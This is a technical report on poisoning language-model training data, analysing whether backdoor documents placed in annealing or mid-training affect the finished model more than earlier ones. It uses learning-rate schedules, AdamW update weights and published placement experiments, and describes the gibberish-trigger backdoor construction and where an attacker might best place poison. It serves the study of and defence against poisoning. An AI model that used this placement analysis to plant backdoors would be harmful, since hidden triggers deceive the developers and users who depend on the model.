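# Poisoned data in the annealing and mid-training stages of language model training

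## Training stages, learning-rate schedules and poisoned data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker writes or alters some of the texts that a developer will train on, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models are exposed to this because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

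Training conditions change as a model works through that text. Near the end of pretraining, the long first part of training, developers usually lower the learning rate (which controls how much each portion of text changes the model) and switch to a smaller, more carefully selected mix of data. If a poisoned document affects the finished model more at this point than it would have earlier, an attacker might need fewer of them.

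### A single training step

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of text and measures the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the batch badly. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

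Language models are trained on large batches of text. The running example below is OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes its full training recipe, which is public. For the version with 7 billion weights, each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so its 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to roughly 930,000 steps.

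The learning rate scales each update to the weights, so halving it makes the same gradient move the weights half as far. OLMo 2, like most large language models, uses a rule called AdamW to turn gradients into updates. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients, divides it by a running measure of how large those gradients have been, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. Because of the division, the size of an update depends much more on the learning rate than on the raw size of the gradient. The W stands for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In OLMo 2, this means multiplying them by one minus a tenth of the learning rate. A high learning rate therefore makes the current batch change the weights more and the contributions of earlier batches fade faster.

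### The order of the stages

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation, 90 to 95 percent of it in OLMo 2. The model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Mid-training follows, with the same task but different data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage that strengthens chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, while preserving the general ability from pretraining.

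Post-training comes last and turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference tuning, which shifts it towards answers that raters preferred; and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs such as correct solutions or working commands. Post-training data does not come from the web in the same way, and an outsider has much less chance of tampering with it.

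### Four learning-rate schedules

A schedule sets how the learning rate changes over a training run. Nearly all schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak (over 2,000 steps in OLMo 2), because large updates at the very start can destabilise training. The examples below omit the warm-up and use OLMo 2 7B's peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The simplest plan is a constant rate: 3 × 10⁻⁴ at the first step and at the last. A cosine schedule instead follows half a wave from the peak down to some minimum. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual formula, which without warm-up reads

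$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the rate at step $t$, $\alpha_{\max}$ the peak, $\alpha_{\min}$ the minimum and $T$ the number of steps in the run. With a minimum of a tenth of the peak, the rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through, about 0.37 × 10⁻⁴ when nine tenths of the run is over, and 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ at the end. Linear decay to zero takes the same amount off at every step, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the halfway point, 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ at nine tenths and nothing at the end.

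*MiniCPM* (2024) introduced the name warmup-stable-decay for a schedule that holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. The decay typically takes about 20 percent of training, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a version with a linear decay to zero. Under that version, the example run stays at 3 × 10⁻⁴ until four fifths of the way through and falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ by nine tenths.

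The rates are easier to compare as percentages of the peak:

| Schedule | Halfway | At 75% of the run | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 55 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Linear to zero | 50 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last fifth | 100 | 100 | 50 | 5 |

At 90 percent of the way through training, the learning rate is five times higher under warmup-stable-decay than under linear decay. At 99 percent, the cosine schedule has the highest rate of the three that decay. How far a document can move the weights therefore depends on the schedule as well as on how late in training the document appears.

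The long flat stretch is practical for developers because they don't have to fix the length of training in advance, as they do with a cosine schedule. *Power Scheduler* (2024) points out that a team can begin the decay whenever it wants to see how good the model is. If it then decides to train for longer, it can go back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the decay.

Under this schedule, the loss stays rather high through the flat stretch and drops sharply once the decay begins. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) explains the drop by assuming that the loss landscape resembles a river valley. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also bounces them between the banks. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing, which reveals progress the model had already made. If this explanation is right, much of the drop would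 occur whatever the late documents contained, so the drop alone is poor evidence that those documents have special influence.

### Annealing and mid-training

In metallurgy, annealing means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly so that internal strains relax. In model training, the learning rate takes the place of the temperature, which is why some authors call the decay phase a cooldown. Mid-training is a newer term, which Walsh and colleagues trace to two sources from 2024, OpenAI and the report by Abdin and colleagues on Microsoft's Phi models.

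The term "mid-training" does not yet have a settled meaning. Tu and colleagues found that the Phi-3.5 team used it for a phase that added multilingual and long-context data, the Yi-Lightning team for a transitional period with a controlled shift in the data, and the OLMo 2 team for learning-rate annealing combined with a new data mix. A second survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), uses the phrase "annealing-style phase", which nearly equates mid-training with annealing. By contrast, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) defines mid-training by its data alone, as continued pretraining on smaller, higher-value datasets, and includes experiments in which the learning rate does not fall during mid-training.

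Annealing is the final part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to or near zero, often on selected data. Mid-training is a separate stage between the bulk of pretraining and post-training, with a new data mix and usually a falling learning rate. This report uses "the last stage" for both where the difference does not matter.

OLMo 2 fits both descriptions, and Walsh and colleagues use both terms for it. For the 7B model, they planned a cosine schedule that would lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens. They stopped it at about 4 trillion, then reduced the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of a selected mix called Dolmino Mix 1124. By the cosine formula, the rate when they stopped was about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, just under a fifth of the peak. The model therefore trained on every document in the last stage at a lower rate than it had used for almost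 all of the preceding 4 trillion tokens. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the last stage would have started at the peak rate.

The team ran the 50-billion-token stage three times from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the final weights. An attacker's document could therefore fall early in one run and late in another. The team also tried peak learning rates up to four times the original in shorter test runs, and found nearly the same loss once the rate had decayed to zero. A finished model's quality is therefore weak evidence of the learning rate used when it trained on a late document, and an outsider can hardly guess that rate.

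Mid-training raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.1 to 67.5. Such a large gain from so little data is a reason to worry about bad data at this stage. The comparison is loose, though, because the OLMo 2 team chose billions of tokens to raise scores of this kind, while an attacker has at most a few hundred documents in someone else's training mix.

### Poisoned documents and backdoors

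A poisoned document is a training text that an attacker wrote or altered to change how the trained model behaves. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a phrase or a type of file path. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

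A simple example is the denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger. In one such experiment, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, the researchers built each poisoned document by taking up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, adding the trigger `<SUDO>`, and then adding 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to associate the trigger with random text.

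Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. For example, if a backdoor is meant to make a model switch from English to German, and the model switches on 150 of 200 prompts containing the trigger, the ASR is 75 percent. Researchers often report two controls as well. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is how often it behaves normally when the input contains something that only resembles the trigger.

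Published success rates are not always comparable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that issue computer commands. Their paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. This measure is sensible for an attacker who gets many tries, but it gives higher rates than counting single attempts would.

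### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining mostly measured the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. On that view, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data, so the same percentage amounts to more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They tested each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents of the gibberish kind, placed at random positions in the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three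 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

This experiment measured the attack by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, instead of using ASR. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack also succeeded at every size with 500 documents, but it failed with 100.

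The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016 percent of the 13B model's training data and 0.0035 percent of the 600M model's. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the 13B model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Within this range of model sizes, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The behaviour was crude, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code.

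What the experiment cannot settle is whether position matters. Let $w(x)$ stand for the effect on the finished model of one poisoned document that arrives when a fraction $x$ of training is over, and suppose for simplicity that effects add up. If $N$ documents lie at random positions, their expected total effect is

$$N \int_0^1 w(x)\,dx,$$

that is, $N$ times the average effect over the whole run. Many different curves $w$ have the same average. Say that the backdoor needs the equivalent of 200 average documents, a figure between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked. If a document in the last tenth of training had three times the average effect, 67 documents placed there would be enough. If it had half the average effect, the attacker would need 400. The outcome at the end of a randomly poisoned run would be the same in both cases.

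Few of the poisoned documents fell near the end of training. If 250 documents are placed at random, about 25 would fall in the last tenth of the run, and about three would fall in a final stretch that takes up the same share of the run as one 50-billion-token pass does in OLMo 2 7B's training.

In Anthropic's charts, the 7B and 13B models begin to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contains 250 or 500 in all. A run with 500 reaches that count in half the time, so the same number of documents worked at two rather different points in training. This is only a small hint about whether timing matters, because the documents in the 500-document runs were also twice as close together, with half as much clean text between them to weaken their effect. Both points also come well before the end of training, which is the part in dispute.

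### The claim and its premises

A poisoned document may affect the finished model more if it appears in the last stage of training than if it appears earlier, in which case an attacker who can poison the last stage would need fewer documents. Newer work has not settled whether this is true. Hu and colleagues again assumed that poisoned documents sit at random positions in the pretraining corpus, and they list as unknown whether poison persists differently when a mid-training phase follows.

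The claim rests first on retention, meaning how much of an acquired behaviour is left after later training. Souly and colleagues found in a separate experiment that a backdoor slowly weakens when training continues on clean data. A poisoned document near the end of pretraining is followed by less pretraining on clean data, so more of its effect should remain. But post-training comes after both early and late poison, and a backdoor that it removed would be of little use to the attacker, however strong it was before.

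The claim also requires the model to learn the behaviour strongly when it trains on the documents, and the falling learning rate counts against this. Under linear decay to zero, the learning rate for a document at the 99 percent mark is one-fiftieth of the rate at the halfway point, and better retention of a much smaller change need not leave a stronger backdoor. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* describes the same trade-off for useful data, where early data produces larger updates but is followed by more training that can weaken its effect. Which effect is larger depends on the schedule, and there is no obvious reason why poisoned data should be different.

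Finally, the attacker must get poison into the last stage of training. It starts on the same route as any other web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted content from web pages into a crawl (a bulk copy of the web), then through the cleaning and filtering that produce a training corpus. Developers then select data again for the last stage, with stricter quality filters and a larger share of curated and synthetic text. A document that passes the first set of filters may well fail the second, and it can then reach the model only earlier in pretraining, if at all.

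## How much each training step contributes to the final weights

In a model trained with AdamW, the final weights are an average of all the updates made during training. Each update's coefficient in that average, called its update weight, depends only on the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, so anyone who knows a developer's settings can calculate it without training a model. The update weight combines two opposing effects of coming late in training, since a late update is followed by less training but is made at a lower learning rate.

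### The running average inside AdamW

Let $\theta_t$ be the value of one of the model's weights after step $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate at that step (written $\alpha_t$ in the cosine formula above), and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, typically 0.1. If $u_t$ is the rescaled average of recent gradients described earlier, AdamW sets

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t .$$

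Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that this rule is itself a moving average. If $x_t$ stands for $-u_t/\lambda$, it becomes

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t .$$

The product $\eta_t\lambda$ is the smoothing factor. If it were 0.01, each new value would be 99 percent the old value and 1 percent the new update.

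Wang and Aitchison worked out the coefficients for a fixed learning rate, where they shrink exponentially with the age of the update. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, did the same for a rate that changes. After two steps, substitution gives

$$\theta_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\,\theta_0 + (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1\lambda\,x_1 + \eta_2\lambda\,x_2 .$$

The update $x_1$ came in with a coefficient of $\eta_1\lambda$, and step 2 then scaled it down by $1-\eta_2\lambda$. Every later step does the same, so in a run of $T$ steps the weight of step $i$ in the finished model is

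$$c_i = \underbrace{\eta_i\lambda}_{\text{learning rate at the step}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)}_{\text{survival through later steps}} .$$

The learning rate determines how much of the update is added to the weights, and survival is the fraction of that amount that remains at the end of training. The learning rate roughly corresponds to acquisition (how strongly a model learns a behaviour from the documents that teach it), and survival roughly corresponds to retention. The coefficients and the share of the random initial weights $\theta_0$ add up to 1.

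In a run of three steps with unrealistically large smoothing factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the last update has a weight of 0.1 in the final weights. The middle update has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the earliest has 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the initial weights keep the remaining 0.27. The last update contributes the least, even though no later step reduces its contribution.

Whether a step outweighs the one before it depends on how fast the learning rate is falling. Comparing $c_{i+1}$ with $c_i$ shows that the later step has more weight only if

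$$\frac{\eta_i-\eta_{i+1}}{\eta_i} < \eta_{i+1}\lambda .$$

The left side is the proportional drop in the learning rate from one step to the next, and the right side is the fraction of all older updates that the later step removes. Under a constant learning rate, the left side is zero, so the later step always contributes more to the final weights. Near the end of a decay to zero, the left side rises towards 1 while the right side falls towards 0, so the later step always contributes less.

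Late updates count for more in this average only because of weight decay. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that as $\lambda$ approaches zero, later steps no longer shrink earlier updates, and the coefficients become proportional to the learning rate. A late document would then have no advantage under a constant learning rate, and would contribute less than an earlier one under a decaying schedule. Later gradients can also undo earlier learning, an effect the coefficients don't include.

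### The timescale

Wang and Aitchison describe $1/(\eta\lambda)$ as roughly the number of recent updates over which AdamW averages. Dividing it by the number of steps in the run gives the timescale as a fraction of training:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T},$$

where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate. If the rate stays at its peak, an update made a fraction $\tau$ of the run ago has about 37 percent of the weight of the newest one, and an update twice as old has about 14 percent. OLMo 2 7B's peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 0.1 give a timescale of about 33,000 steps, or 140 billion tokens. That is a $\tau$ of about 0.036 over its 930,000 steps of pretraining.

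Developers can shorten the timescale by raising either the learning rate or the weight decay. Raising the weight decay shrinks everything older, so late updates make up more of the final weights without being any larger themselves. Wang and Aitchison prove that only the proportions matter in a network whose output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Two training runs of such a network follow the same path, up to scale, if they have the same smoothing factor at every step and the same size of first update relative to the initial weights. Real language models have this insensitivity to scale only in part.

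Findings differ on how the best $\tau$ changes with the length of training. Wang and Aitchison found that it stayed fairly stable as they varied the amount of data for image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter language model. Bergsma and colleagues, citing their own earlier work on language models, report that the best timescale shrinks as the number of training tokens per parameter rises. If so, late updates would make up a larger share of the final weights in heavily trained models, which most released models now are, than a small test run suggests.

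### Four schedules compared

Consider a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 10⁻³, a weight decay of 0.1 and no warm-up. At the peak, the smoothing factor is 10⁻⁴, so $\tau$ is 0.1. The combined weight of the last $n$ steps is whatever they have displaced:

$$1-\prod_{j=T-n+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)\;\approx\;1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j=T-n+1}^{T}\eta_j\Big).$$

For a given weight decay, the share of the final weights that comes from the last stretch of training depends only on the sum of the learning rates in that stretch, which is the area under that part of the schedule.

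Under a constant learning rate, the smoothing factors of the last 10,000 steps add up to 1, so those steps hold $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 percent, of the total weight. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that falls linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run, the average rate in that tenth is half the peak, so the sum is 0.5 and the share is 39 percent. Under linear decay to zero over the whole run, the rate has fallen to a tenth of the peak when the last tenth begins, so the sum is 0.05 and the share is 5 percent. Under cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, the share is 10 percent, the same as if all steps counted equally.

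The weight of individual steps varies much more. In the table below, 1 means an equal share, which is one hundred-thousandth of the total in this run.

| Schedule | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% | Share of the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.001 | 0.07 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 63% |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last tenth | 0.002 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 39% |
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 0.11 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
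| Linear to zero | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5% |

With linear decay, a step's weight peaks 68 percent of the way through the run, at 1.9 times an equal share, and is above an equal share from about 40 to 89 percent. A document at the halfway point counts about 14 times as much as one at the 99 percent mark. With warmup-stable-decay, the weight climbs until the decay begins and then drops, so poisoned data has the most effect at the start of the last stage. A longer decay gives the last tenth of the run less weight. If the learning rate falls over the last fifth of the run, as is more usual, the last tenth holds 22 percent of the total weight and the peak moves to 86 percent.

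The earlier discussion of random placement did not specify $w(x)$, the effect of one poisoned document at each point in training. If $w$ had the same shape as the update weight, an attack that needs the equivalent of 200 documents of average effect would need about 32 in the last tenth of training under a constant learning rate, about 51 under the warmup-stable-decay schedule in the table, and about 410 under linear decay. These figures only illustrate how much the number could vary with the schedule. A later section covers experiments that vary the learning rate while a model learns a backdoor, which are a better guide to the real numbers.

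Changing $\tau$ can reverse the comparison. Under linear decay, the weight peaks when the fraction of the run still to come equals $\sqrt{\tau}$, because at that point the falling learning rate exactly offsets the gain in survival. A shorter timescale therefore moves the peak later:

| $\tau$ | Peak under linear decay | Last tenth, linear decay | Last tenth, warmup-stable-decay | Last tenth, constant |
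|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% of the run | 39% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.03 | 83% | 15% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 2% | 15% | 28% |

At a $\tau$ of 0.03, the last tenth of training contributes more than an equal share to the final weights, even with linear decay to zero. The very last steps still contribute almost nothing, because the learning rate falls to zero whatever the timescale.

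### OLMo 2's last stage

The same calculation applies to OLMo 2 7B. Its last stage ran for 50 billion tokens, or about 12,000 steps if the batch size stayed the same, while the learning rate fell from about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The smoothing factors add up to roughly 0.033, so the stage has about 3.3 percent of the total weight but only 1.3 percent of the tokens. An average document in this stage counted about 2.6 times as much as an average document in the whole run.

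That gives late poison a modest advantage, which varies within the stage. A document at the start of the stage had about five times an equal share, while one nine tenths of the way through had about half an equal share. The 50 billion tokens just before the stage contributed more than the stage itself and made up about 6 percent of the total weight, because the learning rate had not yet started its final drop and the last stage erased only about 3 percent of what came before. An attacker who cared only about this coefficient would do better to target the end of ordinary pretraining, where the web data is also easier to reach.

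The OLMo 2 team averaged three runs of the stage, so a document present in all three gets the average of its three coefficients. This makes a poisoned document less likely to get a very high or very low coefficient by chance.

### Weight and behaviour

An update weight measures a share of the model's weights, not of its behaviour. In OLMo 2, the last stage holds about 3 percent of the update weight, yet it nearly tripled the score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. A small update to the weights can greatly change a behaviour if it goes in the right direction.

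Updates from ordinary text push the weights in different directions from batch to batch and partly cancel out. But poisoned documents that all teach the same response to the same trigger push some weights in the same direction each time, so their effects accumulate. A few hundred of these documents could therefore have a much larger effect than you would expect from their tiny combined coefficient.

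A poisoned sequence can contribute more to an update than its share of the batch. In a batch of 1,024, it would supply only about a thousandth of the averaged gradient if every sequence's gradient were the same size. But gradient sizes vary, and a model that has learned to predict ordinary text well will have a high loss on random tokens after a trigger, so the poisoned sequence can produce an unusually large gradient. AdamW can amplify the sequence's effect on the weights.

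With AdamW's common settings, the current gradient makes up a tenth of the running average of gradients, and its square makes up a twentieth of the running average of squared gradients. A gradient of ordinary size moves a weight by about one learning rate in total, spread over the following steps. A gradient far larger than all recent ones moves it by almost six learning rates. This can also happen to a weight that gets almost no gradient from ordinary text. The poisoned gradient may be tiny after averaging over the batch, but AdamW divides it by an equally tiny number. A rare, surprising document can therefore affect the weights much more than its share of the batch suggests. This could happen at any point in training, so it may help explain why so few poisoned documents are enough, but it gives no reason to expect late ones to have more effect.

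The average also treats each update as fixed, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge in *Straight to Zero*, although each gradient depends on the weights at the time. An early poisoned document therefore slightly changes every later gradient, and the coefficient on its own update doesn't include those changes.

An early update can also become less useful without shrinking, because AdamW computed it for the model at that point in training, and the finished model may represent the same text differently. Bergsma and colleagues describe this with a simplified model in which the weights that best fit a given batch change as training continues. If they change enough, an early update can even push the weights in the wrong direction for the text that produced it. Late documents therefore have a larger advantage than the coefficients show, and Bergsma and colleagues needed a correction of this kind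 to predict the measured re-evaluation curves discussed in the next section.

The calculation does not apply to weights that are exempt from weight decay. Developers commonly exempt the normalisation layers (small components that keep the model's internal signals in a stable range), so the coefficients for those layers depend only on the learning rate. The formula also applies to some other optimisers with weight decay, including MuonClip, but not directly to those without it.

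### Influence estimates that follow the training path

Other research looks at the effect on the model's predictions. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) consider how the finished model's loss on a test text would change if one training example were removed from a specific training step, with the rest of the training data in the same order. Their approach can give two identical documents different scores depending on when they appear in training, whereas older influence methods give them the same score.

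Retraining the model once for every document would cost far too much, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. For a training example $z$ seen at step $i$ and a test text $v$, the change in loss is about

$$\eta_i\;\nabla\ell(\theta_T,v)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_i,z).$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is a gradient of the loss, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. $H_k$ is the Hessian of batch $k$, a matrix that describes how the batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Read from right to left, the formula takes the gradient of the training example, passes it through all later steps, and measures how well the result lines up with the gradient of the test text. The learning rate at step $i$ multiplies the entire expression.

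This has the same two-part form as the update weight, a learning rate times a product over later steps, but with $H_k$ in place of $\lambda$. Weight decay shrinks an old update equally in all directions, whereas the Hessian shrinks it most in the directions that strongly affect the loss on later batches and hardly at all in the others.

That difference could matter for a backdoor. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so the loss on clean text should depend little on how the model responds to the trigger, and clean training might remove the backdoor only slowly. This would help early poison more than late poison, since more clean training follows it. If nearly all of each document's effect survived later training, the learning rate would mainly determine how much the document contributed, and a late document under a decaying schedule would contribute less than an early one. This is an inference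 from the formula, since no experiment in the paper involves poison.

Wang and colleagues also show that later examples reduce an earlier example's influence most when they are similar to it. If many texts about quantum computing come later, removing an early one makes little difference, because the later ones teach the same things. They distinguish this from forgetting, since the model still has the knowledge but no longer depends on that document for it. In an attack with 250 near-identical documents, each early document could get a low influence score while the backdoor stayed strong. Adding up the single-document scores would then underestimate the attack, and late documents would score higher partly because fewer copies follow them.

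To check the approximation, the paper trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, retrained it with single examples removed, and found a high correlation between predicted and actual effects. It then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1 percent of a text collection called the Pile. Average influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low through a long early and middle stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

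This comparison divides each batch's influence by its learning rate, so the late rise mostly reflects survival through later steps, combined with the size and direction of the gradients. Survival also rises towards the end in the AdamW average, so the two methods agree that later training weakens the contribution of earlier data. The rise is not direct evidence that late poison is stronger, because it cannot show whether this weakening outweighs a falling learning rate. Under linear decay to zero, restoring the learning rate would cut a score at the 99 percent mark fiftyfold relative to one at the halfway point.

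A second experiment shows that a single document's influence can depend on when the model sees it in training. Researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model, for three passes over a set of Wikipedia articles. They then examined which training passages most influenced the model's loss on one of those passages, about a military video game. After the second and third passes, the passage itself had the most influence, as one would expect. After the first pass, a passage about the history of war ranked higher. They attribute this to the model having seen the exact copy during the low-influence stretch of training.

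The methods give different results for the start of training. In the AdamW average, the first updates have almost no weight left at the end, and Bergsma and colleagues also measured little influence from specific early batches. Wang and colleagues' scores are high early in training, which they attribute to very large gradients. Their formula uses plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. In plain gradient descent, the size of an update is proportional to the size of the gradient, but Adam's rescaling removes much of that difference, so the formula may overstate the early peak. Early batches could also have a lasting effect by changing how later training proceeds, which the AdamW average ignores. But a general effect on later training does not imply that the model would remember a specific trigger, and a high early score for ordinary text is weak evidence that a backdoor planted in the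 first few thousand steps would last.

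## Where in training useful data has most effect

Developers put their best data last because they expect the finished model to retain it better. Several groups have tested this by training the same model many times and changing only where the useful data goes or how fast the learning rate falls. None of these experiments used poisoned data, but they measure how much a document's position changes what a real model learns from it, while the update weight is only indirect evidence of this effect.

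### The training re-evaluation curve

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves*, Bergsma and colleagues begin with a simple measurement. They take a finished model, run it over its own training batches in the original order, and record the loss on each batch without training any further. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ the final weights, the training re-evaluation curve (TREC) is

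$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\,\theta_T).$$

The batches all come from the same mix of text in random order, so on average no part of the run is harder to predict than another. The curve still isn't flat, because the finished model predicts its earliest batches about as badly as text it has never seen, and some later ones noticeably better. The lowest point marks the part of training the model has retained best.

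The team computed 578 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For a given type of schedule, the shape depends mainly on the timescale $\tau$, and it made little difference whether $\tau$ was changed through the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. A longer timescale moves the low point earlier. With $\tau$ and the number of tokens per parameter equal, the curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model closely matched that of a 111-million-parameter model, despite a thousandfold difference in computation.

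The dip becomes shallower as the number of tokens per parameter rises, so position should matter less in a heavily trained model. Extremely large batches also changed the curve. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that careful placement helps less with such batches because each document adds little that is distinctive to the update.

### Moving a block of code through the run

Bergsma and colleagues tested whether useful data helps most where TREC is lowest. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, with 45 billion from a general mix and 5 billion from a mix that was 30 percent GitHub code. They put the code-rich text into the first tenth of the run for one model, the second tenth for the next, and so on. They repeated all ten placements under three learning-rate schedules and compared the models' loss on held-out text from the code-rich mix. Under every schedule, loss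 was lowest when the code-rich text was in the tenth with the lowest TREC.

One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of the run. The code helped most before the cut, although the rapid fall in ordinary training loss after such a cut might suggest saving valuable data for the last 30 percent. The update weight is consistent with this result. The run's settings imply a $\tau$ of about 0.1, so the tenth of the run just before the cut holds about 60 percent of the total weight, while everything after the cut holds about 3 percent.

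With linear decay to zero, the last tenth was the best of the ten positions, although the curve turned back up at the very end. This is surprising because the last tenth holds only about 5 percent of the total update weight, while the seventh tenth holds nearly four times as much. Late data therefore had more effect on the real models than its coefficient implies. Bergsma and colleagues argue that a smaller block would do best slightly before the end, but a test with ten positions is too coarse to check this.

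They found some support for it in a larger model. They took a finished model with 3.9 billion parameters, already trained on about 900 billion tokens, and trained it on another 18 billion with a learning rate that again decayed to zero. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics either halfway through this additional training or at its end. Halfway was better at all three peak learning rates they tried, but the differences were small. At the highest rate, even the halfway placement left the model worse on held-out mathematical text than it was before the additional training.

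The placement experiment also included a model trained on the same amount of code spread evenly through the run. Concentrating the code in one block was always better than using no code, but it beat even spreading only at the best position under each schedule. If poison behaves similarly, an attacker who aims for the last stage and misjudges the schedule could get a weaker backdoor than one who scatters the documents at random.

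### Predicting the curve from the schedule

A developer cannot train a large model twice to find out where its data should have gone. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve in advance with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{re}}(x) = 1 - c(x)^{p}\,x^{m},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed, $c(x)$ is the update weight at that point, rescaled, and a value of 1 means no better than the baseline. They fix $p$ at one half, which evens out differences in update weight. A position with a quarter of the greatest weight still gets half the dip, before the second factor.

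The second factor, $x^m$, accounts for early updates becoming less useful as the model changes. With $m = 5$, it leaves 59 percent of the effect at the 90 percent mark but only 3 percent at the halfway point. In the example run from the previous section, with linear decay to zero and a $\tau$ of 0.1, the update weight alone puts the low point at 68 percent of training. An $m$ of 1 moves it to 79 percent, an $m$ of 5 to about 92 percent and an $m$ of 10 to 95 percent. A correction of this size would explain why the last tenth came out best.

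In the simplified model mentioned earlier, the weights that best fit a given batch drift as training continues. This drift builds up with the learning rate and the curvature of the loss in the steps that follow. It is larger for heavily trained models and short timescales, and the fitted values of $m$ follow the same pattern.

The team fitted the rule for $m$ on its smallest models and used it to predict curves for models up to 30 times larger. The correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 0.98. At 610 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.84 when the team used one fixed $m$ for all runs.

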